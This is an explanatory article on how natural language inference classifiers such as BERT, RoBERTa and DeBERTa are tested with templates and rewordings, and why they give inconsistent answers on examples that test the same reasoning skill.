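# Why natural language inference models answer differently on examples that test the same reasoning skill

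## What is natural language inference, and how is a reasoning skill tested?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how the meaning of one sentence bears on another. A program reads a premise, which it must take as true, and a hypothesis, then picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if neither holds. Researchers have worked on the task since about 2000, often under the name "recognising textual entailment", because it tests little besides whether a system understands what two sentences mean. By the usual measure, programs now do it well, but many get one example right and then miss another that calls for the same reasoning and differs only in a name, a sentence pattern or a turn of phrase.

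Here is one example of each label, from the dataset on which researchers trained most of the models in this literature:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The speaker in the last pair may rent a flat, so the premise settles nothing about a house.

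The dataset is MultiNLI, or MNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* how they built it from ten kinds of American English, from telephone calls to government reports. They showed a paid worker a sentence and asked for three new ones: one definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The dataset has about 433,000 pairs, including 392,702 for training. Four more workers labelled each pair in the development and test sets, and the official answer was the majority of five labels, counting the original writer's. All five labels agreed on only 58.2% of these pairs.

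A label in MNLI is therefore a careful reader's judgement, not the result of a formal proof. Williams and colleagues discuss a known difficulty, using a premise about a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the right label is neutral if they describe two different boats.

### From a pretrained model to a three-way classifier

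Most of the models at issue descend from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that computes a representation of each word from all the words around it. The first of its two training stages, pretraining, used some 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. BERT learned to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces from their context, and to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Neither task required hand-labeled data.

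The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the network into an NLI classifier. The premise and the hypothesis go in as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the sentences. After the last layer, the network holds a vector C at the position of the front marker, which in the smaller version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. Devlin and colleagues added one new layer on top, a table of weights W with a row for each of the three labels. Multiplying C by each row gives three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

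p(label k) = exp(score k) / (sum of exp(score) over all three labels)

For instance, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs the first label. Training lowers −log p(correct label) over the MNLI training pairs. It adjusts the 2,304 new weights and all of the roughly 110 million pretrained weights, and three passes over the data are enough.

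The smaller BERT scored 84.6% on the MNLI test set and the larger one 86.7%. Always guessing the most common label would score about 36%. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) list higher scores for two successors, 90.2% for RoBERTa, which is BERT with more extensive pretraining, and 91.1% for the large version of DeBERTa, a later model. They also tested five small open language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, by giving them the task as a written prompt without fine-tuning. The best of these scored about 81%.

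Fine-tuned classifiers are an older technology, but they still outperform small prompted models on this dataset. Developers of the largest language models have mostly stopped publishing NLI scores. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found only one major release paper that included any, the one for GPT-3.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

A natural language inference classifier outputs only a label, so any conclusion about its reasoning has to come from which examples it labels correctly and which it doesn't. A single accuracy percentage omits most of that information.

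Suppose that in one test pair out of fifty, the answer depends on the order of two events. A classifier that misses every such pair loses two percentage points of accuracy, which it can easily make up on other pairs.

A more serious difficulty is that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and share their quirks. Workers asked to write something definitely incorrect often use "no" or "never". Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the development pairs containing a negation were contradictions, against roughly a third of pairs overall. A classifier that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will gain as much accuracy on the test set as in training, even if it can't work out how negation changes a sentence's meaning.

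In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, varying only the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. All hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. The researchers then tested them on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, so nobody could have told from the MNLI scores which copies could handle the swap.

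Sorting the test set by skill, for example by scoring sentences with negation separately, reveals less about a model's reasoning than one might expect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa on a different task, judging whether a text is positive or negative in tone. On held-out sentences that contained a negation, the two models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. On sentences written to test negation, such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Presumably, naturally occurring sentences with "not" in them contain plenty of other clues to their tone.

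Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 of the MNLI predictions by Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, that counted as errors under the official labels. They found some room for interpretation in every one. The last few points of accuracy therefore partly reflect how much people disagree.

### Capabilities, templates and three types of test

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a remedy called CheckList. It borrows behavioural testing from software engineering, where a tester designs inputs that exercise one stated function of a program and checks the outputs without looking inside the program. In CheckList, the tester draws up a grid whose columns are types of test and whose rows are capabilities, such as negation, order in time, or keeping track of who did what to whom. "Capability" here means only something the tester expects the model to be able to do. As Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021)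 point out in *LoNLI*, these capabilities need not correspond to separate abilities in the human mind.

To fill a cell with more than a handful of examples, the tester writes a template, a sentence pair with empty slots and a fixed correct label. This one tests comparison:

- Premise: {NAME1} is {COMPARATIVE} than {NAME2}.
- Hypothesis: {NAME2} is {COMPARATIVE} than {NAME1}.
- Correct label: contradiction.

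The slot words come from lists. With John, Mia and Alexia as names, and taller, braver and smarter as comparatives, the template yields 18 examples, among them:

- John is taller than Mia. / Mia is taller than John.
- Alexia is braver than John. / John is braver than Alexia.
- Mia is smarter than Alexia. / Alexia is smarter than Mia.

A hundred names and twenty comparatives would give 198,000 examples. The tester has to work out the correct label only once, as long as no combination of slot words changes it.

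*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) describes CheckList's three types of test in a common form. Each test case consists of one or more inputs and a rule that returns 1 if the model's outputs are as expected and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the share of cases for which the rule returns 1.

A minimum functionality test has a single input and a known label, and the model passes if it outputs that label. Every example from the template above is a test of this type.

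An invariance test compares a model's answers on an original input and one or more versions altered in ways that should not affect the answer. The model passes if its top label stays the same. For example, one could change "Sharon" to "Erin" in both sentences of an MNLI pair and compare the two outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their invariance tests for tone. They counted a changed answer as a failure only if the model's probability had also moved by more than 0.1, which excused small shifts between nearly tied labels.

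In a directional expectation test, altering the input should move the output in a known direction. Their example, again for tone, adds "You are lame." to a message addressed to an airline. The model should not then rate the message more positively. For NLI, the expected change can be from one label to another.

The last two types of test need no correct labels, only an expected relation between outputs, so a tester can run them on any available text. However, a model can pass an invariance test by repeating the same mistake.

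The original CheckList tests covered tone, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Tarunesh and colleagues later built suites for NLI on the same plan.

### Three ways to vary an example

Given the pair "John is taller than Mia" and "Mia is taller than John", there are three ways to make a second example that tests the same skill.

The mildest change to an example is to put different words into the slots of the same template, as in the premise "Alexia is taller than John" with the hypothesis "John is taller than Alexia". One can also use another template for the same capability, such as the premise "Of John, Mia and Alexia, the tallest is John" with the hypothesis "Mia is taller than John". Or one can keep that hypothesis and freely reword the premise, for example as "John has a few inches on Mia". The correct label is contradiction in all three cases.

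Each kind of alteration has different side effects, which matter when interpreting a failure. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, sort earlier studies by what their alterations preserve. Paraphrases keep the meaning and the reasoning but change the grammar and the number of words that the two sentences share. Replacing a shared word in both sentences changes what the pair is about but keeps the grammar, the overlap and the reasoning. If a classifier changes its answer when "John" is replaced with "Omar", the change is hard to justify. If it fails on "has a few inches on", the cause may be the unfamiliar idiom rather than an inability to compare heights. Moving to a new template can also require an extra step, here from "tallest of three" to "taller than each of the others".

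Two examples can test the same reasoning skill but have different correct answers. For example, the premise "John is taller than Mia" entails the hypothesis "John is taller than Mia" but contradicts "Mia is taller than John". The hypotheses differ only in the order of the names, yet a model that gives both pairs the same label must be wrong on at least one. If the names were swapped in both the premise and the hypothesis, the correct label would stay the same.

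The correct label after a swap also depends on the word in the middle. "John is married to Mia" entails "Mia is married to John", but "John admires Mia" is neutral towards "Mia admires John", because either could be true without the other. The three relations fit one sentence pattern but call for three different labels, so a tester who expected the same answer for all of them would mark correct answers as wrong. Consistency must therefore mean giving the answers that related examples jointly require. Those answers are all the same only when the examples differ by rewording or another change that preserves the label.

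### Accuracy and consistency

Consistency in this sense is different from accuracy, as these four items show. Items 1a and 1b are two wordings of one problem, and 2a and 2b are two wordings of another. E stands for entailment, C for contradiction and N for neutral. The last four columns give the answers of four imaginary models.

| Item | Correct | Model W | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
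| 1a. John is taller than Mia. / Mia is taller than John. | C | E | C | C | C |
| 1b. John has a few inches on Mia. / Mia is taller than John. | C | E | C | E | C |
| 2a. Mia is older than Alexia. / Alexia is younger than Mia. | E | C | C | E | E |
| 2b. Mia was born before Alexia. / Alexia is younger than Mia. | E | C | C | C | N |
| Number right | | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Problems with the same answer to both wordings | | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

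Model W is perfectly consistent but gets every item wrong. Model Z has the highest accuracy of the four, but its answer to the second problem depends on the wording. X and Y both get half the items right, but they fail in different ways. X always outputs "contradiction", so it is useless even though rewording never changes its answer. A test that swapped the names in only one sentence would reveal this immediately. Y gets each problem right in one wording and wrong in the other, so someone who tried only 1a and 2a would think it was flawless.

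Real classifiers show something of Y's pattern. Zgreabăn and colleagues took problems from MNLI and a similar older dataset, and generated at least twenty variants of each by replacing a noun, verb or adjective that appeared in both premise and hypothesis. Accuracy across individual variants stayed close to accuracy on the original problems. The researchers then counted a problem as solved only if a set share of its variants were answered correctly, and gradually raised that share. Most models fell below their original accuracy once the required share passed about half, and their scores dropped steeply as it approached 100%. A model that got either all or none of each problem's variants right would score the same whatever the required share, so the drop means that models get some variants of a problem right and others wrong.

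## Do models answer alike on examples built to test one skill?

The standard fine-tuned classifiers of 2021 mostly did not answer alike on examples built to test one skill. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) describes a test of several classifiers on about 184,000 sentence pairs, generated from 194 templates covering 17 capabilities. Accuracy often depended on which word filled a slot in a template, and a model could score 100% on one template and 0% on another for the same capability.

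### How the researchers built the suite

Tarunesh and colleagues started their list of capabilities from an existing classification of the reasoning that MNLI pairs require. It covered reasoning about language itself, such as recognising antonyms, along with logic and outside knowledge. They added arithmetic and pragmatics (what a speaker conveys beyond the words' literal meaning).

The researchers wrote the templates by hand because a pair from a public dataset usually calls for several kinds of reasoning at once, which makes a wrong answer hard to trace to any one of them. Hand-written templates reduce this problem but don't remove it. For example, to work out which of two cities is nearer to a third, a model has to handle both spatial words and numbers. Cause and effect was also hard to write templates for, because the correct answer often depends on more than the form of the sentences.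 The researchers settled for verbs that come in matching pairs, such as "taught" and "learnt". If John taught physics to Mia, then Mia learnt physics from John.

Each template produced 1,000 pairs, or 100 if it needed facts collected from elsewhere, such as the properties of birds and fishes.

If a template has the wrong official label, every correct answer to it counts as an error, up to a thousand times over. As a check, two people independently labelled five random pairs from each template, 970 in all. Their agreement was 0.81 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

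kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the three labels were equally common, the two people would agree by chance on about a third of the pairs, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean that they chose the same label for about 87% of all pairs.

Kappa measures how well the annotators agree with each other, not with the official labels. But Tarunesh and colleagues also printed the annotators' answers for 16 representative templates. The answers matched the official label on 15 of them, with full confidence on 13 and a confidence of 0.8 on two. The annotators split evenly on the last template, about a person asking for one of two objects on a table.

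The main comparison covered three classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI: the small version of BERT, the large version of RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a compact network trained to imitate BERT. RoBERTa was both larger and more extensively pretrained than BERT, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and pretraining.

### Accuracy on MNLI and on the suite

Tarunesh and colleagues later enlarged the suite to 363 templates with 1,000 pairs each and called it LoNLI, which they published in a journal in 2024. They ran the same kind of annotator check and got the same kappa of 0.81. They call the first version of the paper outdated on the page where they released the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

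| Model | MNLI test set | 2021 suite | LoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5 | 59.4 | 53.4 |
| DistilBERT | 82.2 | 54.6 | 50.9 |
| RoBERTa | 90.2 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| DeBERTa | 91.3 | 69.9 | 69.8 |

Every model scored more than 20 percentage points lower on each suite than on MNLI. The suites use short sentences and common words, so length and vocabulary are unlikely reasons for the drop. The ranking of the four models stayed the same.

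Harder training data helped only slightly. Tarunesh and colleagues tested another copy of RoBERTa whose training data included Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool a model. It scored 71.1% on the 2021 suite, 2.9 points more than the copy trained on MNLI alone.

RoBERTa averages 68%, but its accuracy is near-perfect on some capabilities and about 35% on others. This table gives percentage accuracy by capability on the 2021 suite, ordered by RoBERTa's score.

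| Capability | What the templates cover | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | words left out, as in "and Mia is too" | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted: "John's brother is jolly" implies a brother | 93 | 92 | 99 |
| Causal | matching verbs such as "taught" and "learnt" | 70 | 61 | 93 |
| Lexical | synonyms and antonyms | 83 | 85 | 90 |
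| Conditional | statements with a condition | 52 | 47 | 82 |
| Relational | deduction from relations in the text | 71 | 75 | 79 |
| Coreference | whom "he" or "she" refers to | 59 | 61 | 74 |
| Boolean | "and", "or", "respectively" | 64 | 63 | 70 |
| Comparative | "taller than", "the tallest" | 64 | 49 | 68 |
| Taxonomic | kinds of things and their properties | 49 | 60 | 68 |
| World | general facts, such as which country a city is in | 37 | 30 | 68 |
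| Negation | "not" and its relatives | 67 | 69 | 67 |
| Quantifier | "all", "some", "none" | 45 | 45 | 67 |
| Temporal | order of events, dates, times of day | 47 | 41 | 61 |
| Numerical | counting, adding, comparing numbers | 31 | 34 | 53 |
| Spatial | left and right, compass directions, distances | 53 | 40 | 36 |
| Implicature | what a speaker suggests without stating it | 30 | 16 | 35 |

In LoNLI, Tarunesh and colleagues again found high accuracy on the lexical, syntactic and presupposition templates and low accuracy on implicature. DeBERTa, which the first study had covered only briefly, scored about 30% on implicature and 54% on the spatial templates.

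However, some scores changed a lot. BERT's accuracy on world knowledge rose from 37% in the 2021 suite to 90% in LoNLI, and RoBERTa's from 68% to 99%. The earlier suite had five world-knowledge templates, including some about Nobel laureates and about how braking affects a car's speed. LoNLI has two, and the one its paper describes pairs cities with countries. The change in templates probably explains the jump. A capability score therefore depends on the tester's templates as well as on the model.

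### When only the slot word changes

A capability score combines the scores of templates, and a template score combines results on pairs with different slot words. Tarunesh and colleagues called a template passed if a model's accuracy on it was above 80%, failed if it was below 20%, and "unsure" if it was in between. Of the 194 templates in the 2021 suite, 58 were unsure for BERT, 52 for DistilBERT and 28 for RoBERTa. Each template has 1,000 pairs, so sampling error is at most about 1.6 points, and a model that scores 50% really does get many pairs right and many wrong. DeBERTa showed similar inconsistencies, while the copy of RoBERTa trained on adversarial data had fewer unsure templates than the ordinary one.

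The clearest case is a template for negation. The premise says that one person but not another has some profession, and the hypothesis says that the other person has it:

- Premise: {NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}.
- Hypothesis: {NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}.
- Correct label: contradiction.

The profession has no bearing on the answer. The researchers fixed it, varied the names, and tested BERT on 100 pairs for each profession with men's names and another 100 with women's names. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

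| Profession | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0 | 1 |
| poet | 0 | 4 |
| politician | 2 | 35 |
| dancer | 9 | 12 |
| accountant | 12 | 35 |
| singer | 49 | 77 |
| teacher | 62 | 63 |
| doctor | 80 | 77 |
| professor | 92 | 83 |

The researchers tried sixteen professions. With men's names, BERT's accuracy averages 24% across them, but no profession scores between 17% and 32%. A tester who used only doctors and professors would conclude that BERT handles "but not" well, while one who used only engineers and poets would conclude that it can't handle the phrase at all.

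Gender also mattered, though less than profession. The gap for "politician", 2% versus 35%, is far too large to be due to chance in samples of 100.

LoNLI includes this template too. BERT scored 22.5% on it, RoBERTa 19.2% and DeBERTa 82.6%. The researchers' thresholds classify BERT as unsure and RoBERTa as failing, although their scores differ by only about three points, so the counts of unsure templates are best treated as rough.

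The same thing happened with a comparison template. Its premise has the form "Mia is tall. John is taller." and its hypothesis has the form "John is taller than Mia", which follows from the premise. The inference is the same whichever adjective is used, but BERT's accuracy with men's names was 0% for "big", 25% for "smart", 56% for "tall", 99% for "tiny" and 100% for "creepy". Its accuracy with women's names was almost the same for each adjective.

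Tarunesh and colleagues also looked for such effects across the whole suite. They fitted a linear regression that predicts accuracy from a template's slots, its most common other words and its correct label. Slots for colours were associated with high accuracy and slots for years with low accuracy. Slots for names were associated with lower accuracy in BERT than in RoBERTa, which the researchers took as a sign that BERT is more sensitive to changes of name. The regression is weak evidence for that, because it includes whether a template has a name slot but not what happens when one name replaces another. The tables for professions and adjectives are better evidence, because the researchers changed one word and kept the rest of the template fixed.

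### Who was born first?

Slot words aside, a tester can also write several templates for one question. In the 2021 suite, four templates tested whether a model can compare years of birth. A typical premise is "Mia was born in 1998 and John was born in 2004." Two of the templates use "before" or "after" in the hypothesis, as in "Mia was born before John", and the other two use "earlier than" or "later than". For each wording, one template has true hypotheses, with the correct label entailment, and one has false hypotheses, with the correct label contradiction. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

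| Wording of the hypothesis | Correct label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before / after | Entailment | 2.7 | 41.5 | 95.6 |
| before / after | Contradiction | 95.8 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| earlier / later than | Entailment | 93.0 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| earlier / later than | Contradiction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With "before" and "after", BERT is nearly always right when the hypothesis is false and nearly always wrong when it is true. With "earlier than" and "later than", the pattern is reversed. BERT's average scores don't show this reversal, because they are 49% for "before/after" and 47% for "earlier/later than". Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the task is hard for BERT and that the wording hardly matters.

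If the two sets of pairs in the table are otherwise alike, BERT gets 93.0% of the true hypotheses right with "earlier than" and at most 2.7% with "before". At least 90% of them must then go from wrong to right when "before" becomes "earlier than".

The published figures give each model's accuracy but not which wrong labels it gave. They suggest that BERT labels almost every "before/after" pair a contradiction and almost every "earlier/later" pair an entailment, without using the years. Some of the wrong answers may have been "neutral", but even then the years made almost no difference to BERT's answers.

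RoBERTa's scores barely change with the wording. It gets the true hypotheses right and the false ones wrong in both wordings, presumably because it outputs "entailment" whatever the years are. As with the imaginary Model X earlier, a test that only varied the wording would not reveal this. A test with only true hypotheses would be even more misleading, because RoBERTa would score 95.6% and 99.9%.

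It is hard to say which skill RoBERTa lacks here. It has no general difficulty with "before" and "after". When the premise says that John has lunch followed by a history class, RoBERTa is right on 88.6% of the true hypotheses about the order and 96.0% of the false ones. The researchers also found that it could compare numbers of coins. Yet it failed to combine these skills when a question about order in time, such as who is older, required comparing two numbers.

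### Four templates with "respectively"

Another group of templates in the 2021 suite tests whether a model can match two lists. If John and Mia are from Canada and Brazil respectively, then John is from Canada and Mia is from Brazil. With that premise, the four templates and the accuracy on each are:

| Example of a hypothesis | Correct label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is from Canada. | Entailment | 57.1 | 59.2 | 100.0 |
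| John is from Brazil. | Contradiction | 46.0 | 39.3 | 49.5 |
| John is not from Brazil. | Entailment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| John is not from Canada. | Contradiction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All four templates require the same matching of names to countries. A tester who had written only the first and last would have found RoBERTa right on all 2,000 pairs, half labelled entailment and half contradiction, some with "not" and some without. The test would have seemed careful and balanced, and the result would have suggested that RoBERTa had mastered the skill. On the other two templates, which contain the same information, RoBERTa scores 49.5% and 0%.

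A simple rule accounts for three of RoBERTa's four scores: answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not", and "entailment" otherwise. The third row shows only that RoBERTa never answered "entailment", so that it answered "contradiction" there is an inference. In the last row, a score of 100% on contradictions means that it always answered "contradiction".

The rule would give 0% in the second row, where RoBERTa scored 49.5%. By the researchers' thresholds the model was unsure, as if it had wavered from pair to pair. LoNLI suggests otherwise. In it, Tarunesh and colleagues used separate templates for false statements about the first person in the list and about the second:

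| False hypothesis (John and Mia are from Canada and Brazil respectively) | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is from Brazil. | 90.7 | 63.3 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Mia is from Canada. | 0.1 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 24.6 |

RoBERTa was almost always right about the first person and almost always wrong about the second. Its two scores average 48.1%, close to its 49.5% in the earlier suite, and the averages for BERT and DistilBERT are also within about two points of their earlier scores. The 2021 template evidently mixed both kinds of statement, so RoBERTa's 49.5% reflected two opposite, nearly fixed responses rather than uncertainty.

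The premise contains the words "Mia are from Canada" in a row, which may explain why the models accept that Mia is from Canada. A template can be unsure because slot words sway the model, or because it contains two kinds of pair that the tester thought were equivalent. For "but not", the slot word is the cause, because the researchers varied the profession directly. They did not publish a similar breakdown for most of the other unsure templates.

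The weakness extends beyond nationalities and these templates. In *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings Tell*, Cui, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a larger test from facts in Wikidata, an online database, using 139 relations such as where people died. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI was right on 99.7% of the true hypotheses and 47.9% of those that matched a person with the other person's place. Both figures are nearly the same as in the 2021 suite.

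RoBERTa did even worse on other false hypotheses in this test, rejecting only 0.3% of those that assigned both places to one person and 4.5% of those that assigned the same place to both people. Its overall accuracy was 38.1%. A version of DeBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scored 35%, while another version also trained on several other datasets scored 68.5%.

People have little trouble with such sentences. Cui and colleagues also collected 76 real sentences containing "respectively", wrote true and false hypotheses for them, and asked crowd workers to label them. The workers agreed with the intended label 93.4% of the time for entailments and 90% of the time for contradictions. Some of the disagreements were due to the researchers' own mistakes. In one premise, imports and exports exceeded seven and nine million respectively. The researchers had labeled the hypothesis that both exceeded seven million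 as a contradiction, but the workers rightly disagreed, since anything above nine million is also above seven million.

### Telling true hypotheses from false ones

High accuracy on true hypotheses is worth little if the model accepts the false ones as well. The paired templates allow a simple check. Suppose that a model ignores whatever makes the hypothesis true or false. It outputs "entailment" for some share e of the pairs and "contradiction" for some share c, and these shares are the same for true and false hypotheses. Its accuracy is then e on the true hypotheses and c on the false ones. Since each pair gets only one label,

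accuracy on true hypotheses + accuracy on false hypotheses = e + c ≤ 100%.

A perfect model would reach 200%. A sum well above 100% means that the model's output depends to some extent on the difference that matters. Applied to the paired templates that Tarunesh and colleagues printed with their scores, the check gives these sums:

| What the pair of templates tests | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
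|---|---|---|---|
| Whose profession is it, his or hers? | 104 | 100 | 190 |
| Mia is tall and John is taller: who is taller? | 102 | 94 | 189 |
| Lunch is followed by a class: which is first? | 114 | 122 | 185 |
| Who taught, lent or sold something to whom? | 109 | 102 | 161 |
| Who is from where, with "respectively"? | 103 | 99 | 150 |
| Which city is nearer? | 100 | 89 | 139 |
| Who is not from where, with "respectively"? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
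| Who was born earlier or later? | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| Who was born before or after whom? | 99 | 77 | 96 |

In each of these pairs, BERT's accuracies on the true and false hypotheses add up to little more than 100%, so a program that ignored the relevant information could have done nearly as well. On the pronoun templates, BERT's accuracy was 99.5% on the true hypotheses and 4.7% on the false ones, so testing only the true ones would have made the problem look solved.

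RoBERTa scores well above 100% in six of the nine rows, so the averages of 68% for RoBERTa and 59% for BERT understate its advantage. On several of these tasks, RoBERTa reliably distinguished true from false, while BERT hardly did. But in the last three rows, neither model shows any sign of the relevant skill.

The researchers chose these templates for the table because they found them interesting, so the table is not a random sample of the suite. A sum near 100% also does not prove that a model ignores the relevant information, because a template may mix different kinds of pairs, as the one with "respectively" did.

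Counting seems to follow the same pattern. RoBERTa was fairly good at confirming the number of children in a list of names but failed when the hypothesis gave a wrong number. In the LoNLI paper, Tarunesh and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa and DeBERTa may not be able to count and may rely on accidental regularities.

### When the premise leaves the question open

The models had even more trouble when the correct label was neutral.

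If John is taller than both Mia and Alexia, Mia may or may not be taller than Alexia. All three models in the 2021 suite scored 0% on this template, as did DeBERTa in LoNLI. When the premise was only that John is the tallest of the three, BERT scored 16.8%, DistilBERT 1.7% and RoBERTa 0%. When the premise was "John or Mia is optimistic" and the hypothesis was "John is optimistic", no model scored above 2%.

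RoBERTa scored 100% on the simple name swap, from "John is taller than Mia" to "Mia is taller than John", while BERT scored 85.3% and DistilBERT 0%. RoBERTa's overall score of 68% for comparison thus combines templates it always got right with others it always got wrong.

LoNLI added another failure within the same capability. RoBERTa and DeBERTa failed on templates that require chaining two comparisons. For example, the premise "John is taller than Mia, and Mia is taller than Alexia" entails the hypothesis "John is taller than Alexia". A model that can reverse a comparison but can't chain two has learned only part of what "taller than" means.

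RoBERTa did answer "neutral" in other cases. It almost always did so on a template about people asking for objects, where the correct answer is disputed.

### When two answers are defensible

"Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo did not eat all of it, but does not strictly say so, because someone who ate the whole cake also ate some of it. A speaker who knew that Jo had finished the cake would normally have said "all", so listeners infer from the weaker word "some" that the stronger statement is false. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, for example by saying "Jo ate some of the cake. In fact, Jo ate all of it."

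An NLI pair that involves an implicature therefore has two defensible labels. One comes from the logical reading, which considers only the literal meaning, and the other from the conversational reading, which also includes what the speaker suggests.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical reading | Conversational reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the balls are purple. | Not all of the balls are purple. | Neutral | Entailment |
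| Some of the balls are purple. | All of the balls are purple. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| All of the balls are purple. | Some of the balls are purple. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| A fork and a plate are on the table. Mia asked for the plate. | Mia also asked for the fork. | Neutral | Contradiction |

The last example depends on a similar expectation. If Mia had wanted both objects, she would presumably have asked for both, so her request suggests she did not ask for the fork.

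Tarunesh and colleagues put two of these templates into the suite twice, once with each label. On the template with "some" in the premise and "all" in the hypothesis, all three models followed the conversational reading every time and answered contradiction. They therefore scored 100% when the official label was contradiction and 0% when it was neutral.

On the template about requests, RoBERTa did the opposite and followed the logical reading. It scored 99.8% when the official label was neutral and 0% when the label was contradiction. The LoNLI paper describes such shifts between readings as inexplicable.

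BERT and DistilBERT did not follow either reading consistently on the requests. They too scored 0% for contradiction, but only 33.8% and 18.4% for neutral. There are only three labels, so if the two sets of examples were alike, the rest of their answers must have been "entailment". About two thirds of the time, then, BERT would have concluded from Mia's request for the plate that she had asked for the fork, which no reasonable reading supports.

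RoBERTa's switch is easier to defend, because the human annotators behaved in a similar way. When told that someone had hired some of the teachers, they agreed with full confidence that the person hadn't hired all of them. When told that someone had asked for one of two objects, they split evenly over whether this implied that the person hadn't asked for the other. People seem to find the implicature of "some" stronger than the implicature of a request, and a model that takes the conversational reading in one case and the logical reading in the other may have picked up this difference. The evidence is limited, with two annotators and five examples per template, but it suggests that not every switch between readings is a reasoning error.

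MNLI gives models little direct evidence of which reading to use. Jeretič and colleagues had three experts in the study of meaning review 200 of its development pairs. At least two of the experts agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which depended on a contrast such as "some" and "all". Even so, the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, quite reliably treated "not all" as following from "some", which is consistent with the results for all three models in the 2021 suite.

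The double labels also affect the scores. Tarunesh and colleagues counted the conversational versions of these two templates under implicature, and the logical versions under quantifiers and Boolean reasoning. A model that always used the logical reading would get 0% on the conversational versions and 100% on the logical ones, and a model that always used the conversational reading would get the reverse. No model can get both versions right, so a perfect score on the suite is impossible. RoBERTa's 35% for implicature, its lowest score for any capability, partly reflects which reading it used rather than its ability to reason from that reading.

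## How often does rewording a sentence change the answer?

A classifier that fails on artificial template sentences can still give largely stable answers on ordinary text. When researchers reword a sentence from a standard dataset once, a fine-tuned classifier typically changes its answer on about one problem in ten. When they try several rewordings of the same sentence, they find more problems where at least one rewording changes the answer.

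### Ten rewordings of each hypothesis

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI. These were the large RoBERTa, three sizes of DeBERTa, another transformer called BART, and DistilBART, a smaller network trained to imitate BART. The procedure for each classifier was:

1. Run the classifier on a test set and keep only the pairs it labels correctly.
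2. Have Flan-T5-XL, a language model trained to follow instructions, rephrase the hypothesis. The premise stays the same.
3. Give the original hypothesis and the rewording to the same classifier as an NLI pair, in both orders. Keep the rewording only if the answer is "entailment" both times.
4. Continue until the hypothesis has ten different rewordings that pass.
5. Put each rewording next to the original premise and check whether the classifier's label changes.

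In one example, the premise "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face," so it should also entail the rewording "The sweat had built up on his face." Most rewordings were about this mild. On MNLI, the original and reworded hypotheses averaged about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had about 13 in common.

Step 3 makes it hard to blame a changed answer on the rewording. Suppose a classifier answers that the premise entails the hypothesis and that the hypothesis entails the rewording. If both answers are right, the premise also entails the rewording. So if the classifier gives any other answer for the premise and the rewording, at least one of its three answers is wrong, whatever a human reader thinks of the rewording. The same is true for pairs labelled contradiction or neutral.

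However, step 3 also removes every rewording that the classifier fails to recognise as equivalent, and those may be the most likely to change its answer. The step also gives each classifier its own set of rewordings, so comparisons between classifiers are only approximate.

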